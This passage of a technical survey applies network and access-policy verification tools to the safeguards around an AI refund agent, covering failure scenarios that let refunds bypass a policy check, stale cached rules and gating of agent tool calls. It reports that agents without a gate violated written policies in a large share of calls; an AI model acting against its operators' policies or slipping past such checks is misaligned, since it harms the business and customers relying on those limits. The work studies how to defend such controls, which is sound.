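Here $h$ is true when the machine is up, and $m'$ and $c'$ are true when the two programs work. The budget now counts six possible causes: five program failures and one machine failure. With $k=1$ there are seven scenarios, and the solver finds that one of them, the machine failure, breaks constraint B.

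Sharing a machine does not always create this danger. If the two gateways shared one instead, its failure would stop all refunds, and constraint B would hold. If the backup shared one with the policy check, its failure would leave the main gateway up, but that gateway would refuse refunds. The shop could not issue refunds in either case, but a single machine failure would not let an unchecked refund out.

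If no path remains after the deletion test removes the policy check, constraint B holds under every combination of failures, including failures that share a cause. Shared causes matter only when a path remains and the question is how many separate events would open it.

Shared components cause more trouble for minimum cuts. *Tiramisu* (Abhashkumar, Gember-Jacobson and Akella, 2020) describes a four-router network for which ARC gives the wrong answer. The routers at the two ends, A and D, run two routing protocols over the same cable, and ARC's map shows a separate connection for each. ARC calculates that it takes three failures to cut D off from A, so it reports that the network can survive any two. But cutting the shared cable removes two of those connections at once, so two failures are enough to cut D off and the network can survive only one.

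An earlier version of the work, Abhashkumar, Gember-Jacobson and Akella's *Tiramisu* preprint (2019), calls a group of connections that fail together a "hedge". Such groups make a minimum cut much harder to find. *Minimum Label s-t Cut has Large Integrality Gaps* (2019) studies the general problem, in which each connection has a label and removing all connections with the same label counts as one removal. When every label is different, this is the ordinary minimum cut problem, which is solvable in polynomial time. With shared labels it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly, and even a good approximation is very hard to find.

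The problem is somewhat easier if the aim is only to split the network somewhere, rather than to separate two chosen points. The best known algorithm for that version has a running time between polynomial and exponential, and *A tight quasi-polynomial bound for Global Label Min-Cut* (Jaffke and colleagues, 2022) shows that a much faster one is unlikely to exist. The shop needs the harder version because its question is about two specific points, the agent and the payment service.

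Tiramisu, the tool that Abhashkumar and colleagues built, handles shared links with an integer linear program, which is an optimisation problem whose variables take whole-number values. Let $F_i$ be 1 if physical link $i$ fails. The program minimises the number of failures,

$$\text{minimise} \sum_i F_i$$

subject to the conditions that traffic starts at the source and never reaches the destination. Traffic crosses a connection $e$ on the map only if three things hold:

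$$A_e = R_{\text{start}(e)} \wedge \neg B_e \wedge \neg F_{\text{phy}(e)}$$

The traffic has reached the start of the connection ($R$), no routing rule blocks it there ($B$), and the physical link still works ($F$). Two connections on the same cable share the same $F$, so a cable failure removes both but counts as one failure. The shop could likewise give components on a shared machine a common failure variable.

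The minimum cut measures how many failures it takes to stop refunds, not how many it takes to let an unchecked one through. For the refund agent, one failure is enough to stop refunds, because none can get past a broken approval queue. A failed policy check also stops them, but a minimum cut would not detect this because the map still has a path through the backup. Refunds don't take that path while the main gateway is up. They go to the main gateway, which rejects them.

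Tiramisu, by Abhashkumar and colleagues, addresses a similar problem in networks. After a failure, routers may choose a path with a filter that drops the traffic, even though a less preferred path would have delivered it. Tiramisu therefore computes the fewest failures that remove every path and the fewest that move traffic onto a filtered path, and takes the smaller number.

For constraints like B, Tiramisu deletes the waypoint and searches the map, as ARC does, but it also accounts for tags. One router can attach a tag to a route, and another can reject routes with that tag. In the four-router network, such a rule makes one path unusable even when all its links work, but ARC treats the path as valid. Tiramisu avoids this false alarm with a few extra searches that check whether each path has a router that adds the tag and a router that rejects tagged routes, with none in between that removes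 the tag. Similar searches might work for some of the conditions in an agent's deployment, though each kind of condition would need its own.

The extra detail adds little computing time. On four university networks with between 9 and 35 devices, Tiramisu took less than 3 milliseconds per source-destination pair to check whether a forbidden path existed, and about 80 milliseconds for policies that needed an integer program. Across all the networks in the study, its checks took less than 0.08 seconds in small networks and less than 2.2 seconds in large ones. An agent's deployment will usually be smaller than these networks, so computing time is unlikely to prevent anyone from running such checks.

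Finding out which components share a cause of failure is harder. *An Auditing Language for Preventing Correlated Failures in the Cloud* (Zhai, Piskac and colleagues, 2017) cites a study of Microsoft data centres in which unexpected shared dependencies in the network caused 38% of service outages, more than any other type of cause. The paper's tool, RepAudit, uses a database of dependencies to find "risk groups", sets of components whose joint failure would take down a service and all its copies. If two servers hold copies of the same data but connect through one switch, that switch is a risk group of size one. RepAudit can find the 20 most critical groups in a system of 30,528 devices within 20 minutes.

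RepAudit represents a system as a diagram in which failures combine through AND and OR, so an extra failure can never remove a violation. Under Constraint B it can, because the bypass path closes again if the backup also fails. The shop could still use such a diagram by leaving out the requirement that the backup be up. The diagram would then correctly identify the smallest group of failures that violates the constraint, which is the main gateway and the policy check, or just their machine if they share one. But it would also wrongly count larger groups that include the backup as violations.

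### Which settings are safe to change

Another way to avoid both false alarms and long lists of scenarios is to attach a condition to each route. Network researchers call the result a symbolic route, and the verifiers Hoyan and YU use it on large networks. The refund agent has three routes on which money can go out:

| Route to the approval queue | Condition, with the queue and payment service up | Failures needed |
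|---|---|---|
| Main gateway → policy check | Main gateway and check up | 0 |
| Backup gateway → policy check | Main gateway down, backup and check up | 1 |
| Backup gateway directly | Main gateway and check down, backup up | 2 |

A refund goes out only in scenarios that meet at least one of these conditions. The verifier can discard the last route with a budget of one but has to report it with a budget of two. If the backup could skip the check only while the main gateway was up, the last condition would contradict itself, so the verifier could discard the route at any budget.

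Lin, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Explaining Network Configurations Under Failures via Localized Subspecifications*, use symbolic routes to work out which changes to a setting are safe. An ordinary verifier approves or rejects a whole configuration, so an operator who wants to change one value has to guess and run it again. Lin and colleagues instead derive a condition on that value, a "fault-tolerant subspecification". For a setting $h$, it is

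$$\Psi(h) = \bigwedge_{F} \psi_F(h)$$

where $F$ ranges over the scenarios within the budget and $\psi_F(h)$ is what scenario $F$ requires of the setting. Any new value that satisfies $\Psi(h)$ keeps the property true in all those scenarios, provided that nothing else changes.

One example is a network of four routers in which R4 must be able to reach addresses at R1 without going through R3. R4 gives each neighbour a preference number and chooses the available route with the highest number. Routes through R2 have a preference of 200, the direct route to R1 has 100, and routes through R3 have 50. An operator wants to raise R3's number to 150.

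With no failures, this is safe because R2 still has the highest number. But if the link between R1 and R2 fails, R4 chooses the forbidden route through R3, at 150, over the direct route, at 100. R3's number must therefore be below 100 in this scenario. If the direct link between R1 and R4 fails instead, the number only has to be below 200, and if the link between R1 and R3 fails, it can be anything. To meet all these requirements, the number must be below 100.

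To do this automatically, the method writes each router's configuration as conditions for an SMT solver and computes the symbolic routes, discarding any that need more than $k$ failures. It then lets the chosen setting take any value, simplifies the conditions for each remaining route, and combines the results. It also records which failures produced each limit, so the operator can see why the limit exists.

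Values that satisfy the result are safe if the symbolic routes describe the network correctly, but the method may also rule out safe values. The example gives a range of 50 to 200 for the direct route's number. (A diagram in the paper misprints the 50 as 500.) The lower limit is necessary, but the upper one isn't, because with a value of 300, R4 would normally use the direct route, which also avoids R3. The method excludes 300 because it preserves the network's current choice of routes as well as the stated requirement.

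Lin and colleagues have so far run their prototype only on this network, where it took 0.1 seconds to compute the routes and 6 seconds to derive the condition. They list required intermediaries among the properties they want to add.

The refund agent is small enough to work out by hand. The main gateway's failure setting matters when that gateway is up and the policy check is down. This takes one failure, so the main gateway has to fail closed for any budget of one or more. The backup's setting matters only when the main gateway and the check are both down. If they run on separate machines, the backup can fail open or closed with a budget of one, but has to fail closed with a budget of two. If they share a machine, one failure can take down both, so the backup has to fail closed even with a budget of one. The shop might therefore correctly tell its staff that the backup's setting doesn't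 matter for single failures, and then make that advice wrong by moving the check onto the main gateway's machine.

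## How well do such checks work in computer networks?

Computer networks are the closest precedent for the refund agent. An operator may want all traffic for some group of machines to pass through a firewall. When a link fails, the routers automatically choose new routes, which might bypass the firewall.

*Symbolic Router Execution* (Zhang, Wang and Gember-Jacobson, 2022) gives an example with three routers, each connected to the other two. Router C leads to a large block of addresses, and the operator wants traffic for the upper half of the block to go through router B. C therefore announces the whole block to both neighbours and makes a separate announcement for the upper half to B alone, which B passes on to router A. Routers follow the most specific announcement they have, so A sends traffic for the upper half through B.

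If the link between A and B fails, A loses the specific route. It still has C's announcement for the whole block, which includes the upper half, so it sends the traffic straight to C. The operator has therefore set up a filter at C that discards traffic for the upper half if it arrives directly from A. Without the filter, a single link failure would open a bypass path.

### Tables and configurations

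A router's forwarding table lists where the router currently sends traffic for each destination. The router computes this table from its neighbours' messages and its configuration, a file of rules that the operator writes. A verifier can check either the tables or the configurations.

Checking tables covers much more than sending test packets, since one run can cover every possible packet between two machines. But it finds an error only once the faulty tables are in place, as *A General Approach to Network Configuration Verification* points out. If C had no filter, all three routers' tables would look correct until the link failed. A configuration check works out in advance which tables the routers would compute after a failure. For the refund agent, checking tables is like watching where refunds go today, and checking configurations is like reading the backup gateway's settings before anyone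 needs the backup.

*Accuracy, Scalability, Coverage* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reports that Microsoft checks tables across its data centres with a tool called RCDC. Ye, Yu and colleagues built the verifier Hoyan for Alibaba's network. Alibaba chose to check configurations to catch errors before they reached live routers.

Configuration checks are harder because routes affect one another. In one of Minesweeper's examples, the operator wants certain traffic to leave through a neighbour called N1. A tool that looks only at the route through N1 reports that it will. A tool that also looks at a route through N2 reports that it won't, because one router prefers the N2 route. But a third route, through N3, stops the N2 route from reaching that router, so the traffic does leave through N1. The first tool was right only by luck, since it ignored the other two routes.

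### VMN: verifying networks with firewalls

The verifier closest to what an agent deployment needs is VMN (Verification for Middlebox Networks), by Panda and colleagues. Middleboxes such as firewalls are harder to verify than routers because their treatment of a packet can depend on earlier packets. For instance, many firewalls accept a packet from outside only if a machine inside has already opened the connection. No algorithm can decide every question about networks with such memory, so VMN focuses on two kinds of requirement.

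A pipeline requirement specifies which middleboxes some traffic must cross and in what order. For example, web traffic may have to cross a firewall and then a cache. The requirement can name a particular firewall or accept any. Constraint B resembles a pipeline requirement. A reachability requirement specifies that packets of some kind never arrive at some machine. Constraint A resembles this, since no refund above $500 may reach the payment service.

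VMN splits the work accordingly. To check that switches and routers carry packets through the right middleboxes, it runs an existing table checker on their tables for each failure scenario. It then uses an SMT solver to check that the middleboxes stop forbidden packets.

The formulas use three events: a component sends a packet, receives one, or fails. For example, machine $d$ must never receive a packet that came from machine $s$:

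$$\forall n, p:\ \mathbf{G}\,\neg\big(\text{rcv}(d, n, p) \wedge \text{src}(p) = s\big)$$

Here $p$ is any packet and $n$ is whichever component delivered it to $d$. Requirements can also refer to past events. For example, a weaker version of this requirement lets $d$ receive packets from $s$ only over a connection that $d$ has already used to send something. Constraint B has a similar form, because it allows a payment only after an approval.

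VMN models time as a series of steps, with one event per step. A machine may send a packet, a middlebox may process one, a component may fail, or a failed component may recover. The solver can put these events in any order, however unlikely, as long as packets on the same link stay in sequence. VMN can therefore represent a firewall that fails briefly and recovers without its record of accepted connections.

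Each middlebox's description labels it as fail-closed or fail-open, or an engineer can write out its failure behaviour by hand.

For the refund agent, no single label on the policy check would be right for both gateways, so the engineer would have to describe the failure behaviour by hand in each gateway's model.

#### Slicing

The solver slows down as the network grows, so VMN looks for a slice, a small part of the network for which any result also holds in the whole. Packets between machines in the slice must never leave it, and its middleboxes must be able to reach the same states as in the full network.

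Firewalls usually keep a separate record for each connection, so traffic outside the slice can't affect connections inside it. A cache shares its memory among all users, but it usually treats a stored copy the same way no matter who first requested it. A slice with a cache therefore needs one machine from each group that the network treats alike.

Panda and colleagues tested this on a model of an internet provider's network. A check took a median of 0.21 seconds on a slice and about six minutes on the entire network with 250 subnets. The subnets fell into three groups, and those within a group had the same rules, so checking three slices covered them all.

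The same idea should work for agents. If the policy check judges each refund separately, verifying one arbitrary refund covers all of them. Verifying a limit on a customer's total refunds would require a larger slice that contains every refund to that customer.

#### The classification oracle

Some middleboxes classify packets, for example as malicious or as part of a Skype call. VMN divides such a middlebox into a classifier and a forwarding rule. It replaces the classifier with an "oracle" that assigns each packet to classes, so it doesn't model how packets are classified. The solver can choose any assignment, and VMN checks that the network handles the packet correctly given its classes.

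VMN can therefore prove that every packet the firewall *classifies* as malicious is blocked, but not that every malicious packet is blocked. Panda and colleagues say their results may be wrong if a classifier makes mistakes, and they leave classifiers to separate testing. Assuming that the classifier is correct is a modest assumption when a firewall only reads an address, but a large one when it has to recognise an attack or when the classifier is a guard model.

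The oracle can also cause false alarms. For example, the solver may treat one packet as part of both a Skype call and a music stream unless someone adds a rule against this.

#### What VMN found

Panda and colleagues planted errors in a simulated data centre with 1,000 machines, based on the kinds of mistakes that Potharaju and Jain had found in real data centres. They deleted firewall rules, removed rules from backup firewalls only, and changed routes so that some packets went around the backup intrusion detector when the primary was down. The last error is almost the same as the refund agent's bypass path. VMN found every violation, checking about three requirements per second. This is good evidence that the method catches these kinds of errors, but we can't tell from planted errors how often it would find errors in a working network.

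A subtler planted error involved the "scrubbing" box to which internet providers often send suspicious traffic. The box discards attacks and forwards the rest. In the faulty version, this detour bypassed every firewall, so traffic the box forwarded could reach machines that should accept nothing from outside. An agent's deployment would have the same flaw if it sent suspicious refunds to a special reviewer whose approvals went straight to the payment service.

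### Verifying larger networks

VMN needs to be told which routes the network uses after each failure. Configuration verifiers work this out themselves.

Minesweeper writes one formula that describes every state in which the routing can settle, then uses a solver to search for a settled state that breaks a given requirement. Its developers ran it on 152 real networks belonging to a large cloud provider and found 120 violations of four requirements. Some were serious because they could have let an outside network take over the addresses that operators use to manage their routers.

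However, one big formula becomes slow to solve. Prabhu, Chou and colleagues (2019) report that Minesweeper needed more than four hours to check a network of 245 devices for loops. Their tool, Plankton, runs a simplified routing protocol inside a model checker. It finds routes much as real routers do, and it tries alternatives only where a choice, such as which link fails, could change the outcome. It checked networks of over 300 devices in less than a second.

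Plankton also saves time by checking groups of packets separately, but it must apply the same failures to groups that depend on each other. Otherwise it could combine a route that needs a certain link with one that exists only when that link is down.

Many routers in a data centre play identical roles, so a verifier can also save work by merging them into one. But a router that loses a link no longer behaves like the others in its group, and merging hides backup paths, so the verifier has to split some groups to account for failures. Ye and colleagues found that exploiting symmetry helps little on Alibaba's wide-area network, which connects data centres around the world and is much less regular.

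Their verifier, Hoyan, simulates how routes spread and records the condition under which each route exists, as in the refund agent's list of symbolic routes. When checking for up to three failures, Hoyan discarded 61% of the possibilities because they required more than three failures, 27% because they were impossible and 10% because of routing policies, leaving 2%.

*CB-VER* (Zhang, Alberdingk Thijm and colleagues, 2026) checks routers and links separately instead of solving one large problem. For each router, an engineer writes one condition covering every route it might hold at any time, and a "settled condition" covering the routes it may hold once the network has settled. For each link, a solver checks whether a sender that meets its settled condition always brings the receiver to meet its own. If the links that pass this test connect the destination to every router, all routers eventually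 meet their settled conditions.

Checking for failures then means looking for small cuts, which are sets of links whose loss disconnects the graph. If the graph of successful links stays connected after the loss of any $k$ links, the property survives any $k$ link failures. To require a firewall, the engineer can give each route a mark that turns on when the route passes through the firewall, and require the mark to be on in every router's settled route.

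The table compares some of these tools and YU, a verifier for traffic loads. Li, Yuan and colleagues developed YU for Alibaba and described it in *A General and Efficient Approach to Verifying Traffic Load Properties* (2024).

| Verifier | Network | Failure budget | Time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper | 20 routers from Alibaba's network | 3 | Over 2 hours | Ye and colleagues |
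| Plankton | The same 20 routers | 3 | Ran out of time | Ye and colleagues |
| Hoyan | The same 20 routers | 3 | 14 seconds | Ye and colleagues |
| Hoyan | Alibaba's whole wide-area network, with hundreds of routers | 3 | About 4 hours | Ye and colleagues |
| YU | The same network in 2024, with about 1,000 routers | 2 | 28.6 minutes | Li and colleagues |
| CB-VER | A synthetic data centre with 2,000 routers | 19 | Under 20 seconds, after up to 20 minutes of verification | Zhang and colleagues |

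The times are not directly comparable. Each tool does best in its own developers' tests, and Plankton was faster than Minesweeper in one set of tests but slower in another. YU checks something different from the others, and CB-VER needs an engineer to write the conditions, which took between 22 and 61 lines of code. In a data centre of this standard design and size, each router at the bottom has 20 links upwards, so CB-VER's budget of 19 link failures is one short of the number that could cut a router off.

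Still, the tools can check millions of scenarios. Alibaba's network had about 4,000 links when Li and colleagues tested YU on it, so checking for up to two link failures covers about eight million scenarios. In *S2*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider earlier verifiers unusable above 10,000 switches, but an agent's deployment with a few dozen components is far below that limit.

### Daily use at Alibaba

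Alibaba has used Hoyan since 2018 and now uses both Hoyan and YU in its daily operations. In *New Evolution of Hoyan*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2025) report that Alibaba's network has grown to more than 2,000 routers. Hoyan now spreads its simulations over many servers and finishes in minutes. It checks on the order of a hundred planned changes a week and finds on the order of ten dangerous ones a year.

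Misconfiguration once caused 56% of the network's incidents and now causes 5%. If other incidents stayed equally common, incidents from misconfiguration fell by about 96%. The true reduction could be smaller, since the share also falls when other incidents become more common. But Ye and colleagues had already reported that incidents triggered by updates fell by more than half in Hoyan's second year, so much of the improvement is probably real. It is harder to say how much of it Hoyan caused, because the network and its operators' other practices changed too.

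Most of this benefit seems to come from checking planned changes. Yuan and colleagues report that Hoyan's checks of failure scenarios found only about five problems on the live network, though these faults would probably have stayed hidden until something broke.

Ye and colleagues also looked for routers that should have been interchangeable but weren't, allowing for up to one or two failures. They found many, mostly where daily updates had changed one router in a group but not the others.

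An error can also have no effect until someone changes a different setting. In one case, Alibaba's operators wanted to move traffic to a newer part of the network by deleting a rule from two routers. One router was already missing another rule that the new route needed, so Hoyan predicted that the deletion would send traffic on a detour and overload a link. Existing misconfigurations accounted for 15.6% of the risks that Hoyan found in 2024.

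YU looks for overloaded links and lost traffic rather than missing intermediaries. In one fault it found, a router that lost its link to the wider network would keep attracting traffic and discard it, although other paths still worked. The refund agent could fail similarly if the main gateway lost contact with the policy check but kept receiving refunds that the backup could have handled properly.

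A change can pass a check and still be unsafe. Alibaba's operators once planned to move traffic for a list of addresses from one internet provider to another. Hoyan confirmed that the traffic would move, but it also predicted an overload. When the operators added a requirement that no other traffic move, Hoyan showed that the change would affect other addresses too. An operator had typed `ip-prefix` instead of `ipv6-prefix`, which made that manufacturer's routers apply the change to every IPv6 address.

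### When the model is wrong

To predict this, Hoyan needed an accurate model of how one manufacturer's routers treat a mistaken command. Manufacturers interpret the same protocols differently, and their documentation often omits the details. For example, if a configuration refers to an undefined routing policy, some routers accept the route and others reject it. A verifier with the wrong default can approve a network that lets forbidden traffic through.

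Ye and colleagues compared Hoyan's predicted routes with the routers' actual tables. At first, the predictions were 50% accurate or less for half of the address blocks. The team then built a tool that traces each mismatch to the first router where prediction and reality differ, which helped them correct the model. Six months later, the predictions were perfectly accurate for 95% of the address blocks.

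The work didn't end there. Yuan and colleagues list 16 further manufacturer-specific behaviours that they discovered later. They also sorted the causes of the mismatches they found between September 2022 and March 2023:

| Source of the mismatch | Share |
|---|---|
| Monitoring data, such as missing routes or an outdated map of the network | 54% |
| Preparing the data, including reading configuration files | 19% |
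| Hoyan's simulation, including manufacturer-specific behaviour | 19% |
| Unknown | 8% |

Wrong information about the network was therefore a bigger problem than wrong reasoning about it. I expect the same for agents, where the verifier needs an accurate list of tools, credentials and failure settings.

Proving a verifier correct doesn't remove this problem. Zhang and colleagues used Lean to prove that CB-VER's method is correct, but the proof takes the description of the network as given. When they ran CB-VER on the configurations of Internet2, a real network, it reported four violations. They caution that these may not be actual bugs, because the live network may operate under restrictions that the model leaves out. Hoyan's method has no such proof, but Alibaba compares its predictions with the live network every day. That comparison may well give an operator a stronger reason to trust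 a result than a proof would.

Alibaba's operators also use Hoyan to find faults in the routers themselves, by comparing the live network with Hoyan's prediction after a change. This only makes sense because they have already spent years correcting the model.

The list of failures can be incomplete too. Network verifiers mostly consider failed links, and they can treat a failed router as the failure of all its links, as Zhang and colleagues do in *Symbolic Router Execution*. This doesn't cover a router that keeps running but fails to apply one of its filters. Verifiers can also omit settings. Yuan and colleagues attribute the misconfiguration incidents that still occur to settings that Hoyan doesn't check, such as the maximum packet size.

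### Before the routes settle

Minesweeper and Plankton check only the routes that the routers settle on after a failure, so it matters whether a failure leads to exactly one set of settled routes.

A network may have no settled state, because some configurations make routers switch back and forth forever. Minesweeper then finds no settled state that breaks the requirement and so reports no violation, just as a solver does when its rules contradict each other.

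A network may also have several possible final states. Ye and colleagues describe a planned change at Alibaba in which two routers could settle on either of two exits, depending on which announcement arrived first, though the operators had intended only one. A simulator that runs only one order of messages can miss this. The verifier Hoyan checks both outcomes, and it caught the error before the change went live.

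CB-VER handles message order more generally. Its proof covers messages that arrive late, twice, out of order or not at all, provided that working links keep delivering newer ones. It also allows routers to keep switching routes, as long as every route they use is acceptable. But the properties it proves only have to hold *eventually*, and permanently after that. In the notation used for constraint B, they have the form $\mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{G}\,\psi$, where $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some point". A network that lets traffic bypass its firewall for several seconds after a failure can still satisfy such a property.

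An operator might accept this for a firewall that only enforces a policy on ordinary web traffic, but the shop can't accept it for refunds. Constraint B has the form $\mathbf{G}\,\psi$, so one unchecked refund during the switch to the backup gateway violates it.

Existing methods cover part of this gap. CB-VER has the engineer write a condition on every route that a router might hold at any time, and the engineer could make that condition require the firewall. Even then, a packet crosses several routers, whose tables may change along the way. VMN follows individual packets step by step, but it uses a fixed set of tables for each failure scenario and doesn't simulate how routers arrive at them.

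The refund agent has only two gateways and a simple rule for switching between them, so a verifier can probably model the switch itself, including the moment when the backup has taken over but the main gateway is still processing a refund.

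## How can permissions be checked for every possible request?

A route check can show that every refund goes through the policy check, but not how large a refund the policy check will approve. Constraint A limits refunds to $500, and whether it holds depends on the rules the policy check applies. An engineer has to know what decision these rules produce for every request the agent could send. SMT solvers suit this task well because most access policies have no loops and no memory, so each decision depends only on the rules and the request.

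### Turning a policy into a formula

A request to a cloud service specifies who is asking, for what action and on what resource, along with details such as a network address. Amazon's cloud permissions are lists of statements that allow or deny requests with certain values. The service refuses a request unless at least one statement allows it and none denies it. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe a tool called Zelkova that turns such a list into a formula. For a request $x$,

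$$P(x) = \Big(\bigvee_i \text{allow}_i(x)\Big) \wedge \neg\Big(\bigvee_j \text{deny}_j(x)\Big)$$

To check the policy against a limit $R$, the solver looks for a request that the policy allows and the limit forbids:

$$P(x) \wedge \neg R(x)$$

If policy $P$ allows no request that policy $R$ denies, $P$ is at most as permissive as $R$, and the limit $R$ sets holds for every request. Zelkova's users write $R$ in the same policy language as $P$, so they don't have to learn a second one.

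One of the paper's examples is a university folder that holds an exam and its answers. The policy lets everyone read the folder but denies students the answers. This reasonable-looking policy lets outsiders read the answers, because "everyone" includes people outside the university and the denial applies only to students. If an administrator specifies that files may be read only from the university's own network, the solver finds that the policy violates this limit.

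Missing values cause subtler errors. In another example, a policy lets anyone send a message to a queue if every source the message lists is a particular trusted one. A message that lists no source meets this condition, so anyone can send one. A refund rule requiring that "every currency in the call is dollars" would likewise accept a call that names no currency. A tester would probably not think to omit the field, but a solver covers that case along with the rest.

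### When an older policy takes over

Suppose the shop used to allow refunds up to $1,000 and has since lowered the limit to $500. The policy check normally downloads the current rules, but it keeps a cached copy of the old ones and uses it when the download fails. The solver looks for a refund that the cached copy allows and the current rules refuse:

$$(\text{amount} \le 1000) \wedge \neg(\text{amount} \le 500)$$

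It returns an amount between the two limits, say $700. This is a counterexample to constraint A in any scenario where the download has failed and the refund can still reach the payment service.

The same approach covers every other way a failure can change the rules. For example, a gateway effectively switches to a policy that allows nothing if it fails closed, or everything if it fails open.

| State of the safeguard | Rule in effect | A refund above $500 that it allows |
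|---|---|---|
| The check uses the current rules | Amount is at most $500 | None |
| The check uses the cached copy | Amount is at most $1,000 | $700 |
| No decision arrives, and the gateway fails closed | Allow nothing | None |
| No decision arrives, and the gateway fails open | Allow everything | $50,000 |

Let $P_F$ be the rule in effect in failure scenario $F$. As far as the rules are concerned, constraint A holds across all failures if

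$$\forall F \in \mathcal{F},\ \forall x:\quad P_F(x) \rightarrow \text{amount}(x) \le 500$$

Many scenarios share the same rule, so the solver needs to check each rule only once. The refund agent has 32 scenarios, not counting stale rules, but only the four rules in the table can apply to its refunds. Listing every rule that could take effect, including old copies on backup machines, is harder than checking them. An employee in the approval queue might reject the $700 refund, but constraint A must hold whatever the employee decides.

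Comparing old and new rules also shows which updates are risky. If the shop raises its limit, a stale copy refuses some refunds it should now allow, which annoys customers but doesn't break constraint A. If the shop lowers its limit, every stale copy becomes dangerous until someone replaces it. The shop could deal with this by having the check refuse refunds when it can't confirm that its rules are current. It could also set the same $500 limit in the payment service, so that a $700 refund would need both limits to be out of date. (What happens to a refund already under way when the limit changes is a question of timing, which a comparison of policies can't answer.)

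### Policy checks at Amazon

Backes and colleagues reported in 2018 that Zelkova handled between a few million and tens of millions of calls a day. One of its uses is to label customers' storage folders as public or not. The abstract of a later talk, *Zelkova*, reports over a billion SMT queries a day. One call could produce several queries, so the two figures may not be comparable, but both show that this kind of proof can run routinely.

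Zelkova took less than 160 milliseconds on 99% of a sample of one million questions. This speed isn't guaranteed, because Amazon's policies can contain text patterns with wildcards. These make the general problem PSPACE-complete, and no known algorithm solves every large problem of this kind quickly. Two leading solvers couldn't determine whether any text matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`, so AWS built a third solver for such patterns. Zelkova runs all three at once and uses the first answer. If no answer arrives in time, it returns "unknown", which an engineer who wants a guarantee has to treat as a failed check. Limits on refund amounts are simple comparisons, so they should rarely cause this problem.

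A refund may have to satisfy several policies, such as the gateway's rules, the customer's permissions and the payment service's rules. Checking each policy separately and combining the answers can give the wrong result. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a role called Ace, in one customer's account, tries to read a file in another customer's folder. Ace's own policy allows this. The folder's policy allows Ace's account but doesn't name Ace, so a separate check of that policy finds that it doesn't allow Ace's request. AWS does allow the request, because the account can pass its permission on to Ace.

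To get this right, Barnett and colleagues' tool evaluates the folder's policy twice, once for Ace and once for the account. If $I$ is Ace's policy, $R$ is the folder's and no statement denies the request, then

$$\text{allowed} = I(\text{Ace}) \wedge \big(R(\text{Ace}) \vee R(\text{account})\big)$$

This formula describes how AWS's software combines policies, and the description could be wrong. Barnett and colleagues tested it against the real software on about 1,500 cases, which covered the possible combinations of policy types and decisions, and the formula and the software agreed on every case. The tests also revealed two cases that AWS's public documentation didn't cover properly, and AWS changed it. The tests are strong evidence that the formula is correct, but they don't prove it, and every proof about a set of policies relies on the formula being correct. The tool now answers about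 two million requests a week, 99% of them within 349 milliseconds.

### Cedar and AgentCore

Amazon designed its newer language, Cedar, to be easy to analyse. Cedar has no loops, the order of its rules makes no difference, and a rule that forbids a request always overrides one that permits it. Branscombe (2026) describes Cedar as a policy language with a formally verified engine that developers can build into their own applications. A verified engine should apply the rules correctly, but the shop can still write the wrong rules. Cedar's open-source analyser helps find some of these mistakes.

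AWS uses Cedar in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. The service's policy feature became available to all customers in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). When an administrator attaches rules to a gateway, the analyser checks them together, and AgentCore rejects the whole set if the analyser finds certain logical errors. In an example from AWS, one rule permits refunds below $100 for gold customers, while another forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. Either rule might look sensible alone, but together they block every refund for gold customers.

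The analyser can also compare two versions of a policy. In another example, a rule gives a discount on orders of 50 or more items, except for limited-edition products. Someone edits the exception so that it applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The added condition narrows the exception, which makes the policy more permissive even though the edit looks stricter. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. The shop could use the same comparison to check whether an old copy of its rules is dangerous.

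AgentCore policies can now include judgements that a solver can't analyse. Since June 2026, they have been able to call filters that check for prompt injection and sensitive data (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). In December, AWS also made filters from other companies generally available (Gibson, *Check Point announces integration with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, 2026). As with VMN's firewalls, a proof about such a policy doesn't show that the filters are accurate.

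### Translating written policies into rules

Companies usually write their policies in ordinary language, which has to be translated into formal rules before a solver can check it. AgentCore can use a language model to draft Cedar rules from an administrator's description, and a program checks that the rules refer to real tools and parameters. The analyser then looks for rules that allow everything, refuse everything or contain impossible conditions, and AgentCore uses any errors it finds to guide corrections. AWS reports that this significantly improves accuracy but gives no figures.

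These checks find rules that make no sense, but they can miss a sensible rule that is wrong. If the model writes a refund limit of $5,000 instead of $500, the rule still refers to a real tool, allows some refunds and refuses others, so it passes every check. The solver will then correctly prove that no refund exceeds $5,000.

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured how often such translations go wrong. Their system splits a written policy into clauses and asks a language model to turn each clause into rules. Each rule names some tools and a condition that either blocks them or must hold before the agent can use them. The model must choose each condition from a list that a person prepared. The system runs the translation five times, repairs or rejects faulty rules, and keeps the rules that a majority of runs produced.

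One retail clause requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never have used any of them. NOMOS detects this error without a solver by comparing the tools a rule blocks with the tools that can satisfy its condition. Because it checks rules one at a time, it can miss two rules that each block the tool the other needs.

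Yu and colleagues tested the resulting rules on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-Bench with written policies for its customer-service tasks. A gate checked every tool call made by an agent running on a fairly small open-weight model. The researchers counted violations with a separate set of rules they had written by hand, to avoid grading the tested rules against themselves.

| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
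| Rules proposed in five translations | 79 | 53 |
| Proposed rules with structural faults | 29 | 7 |
| Rules in the final gate | 10 | 5 |
| Violations without the gate, as a share of calls that change something | 66.3% | 30.8% |
| Violations with the gate | 2.6% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed without the gate | 39.2% | 52.4% |
| Tasks completed with the gate | 47.6% | 50.2% |

Merging duplicates accounted for most of the drop from 79 proposed rules to 10, but the repairs were still essential. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks on a similar batch of rules, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules couldn't work at all.

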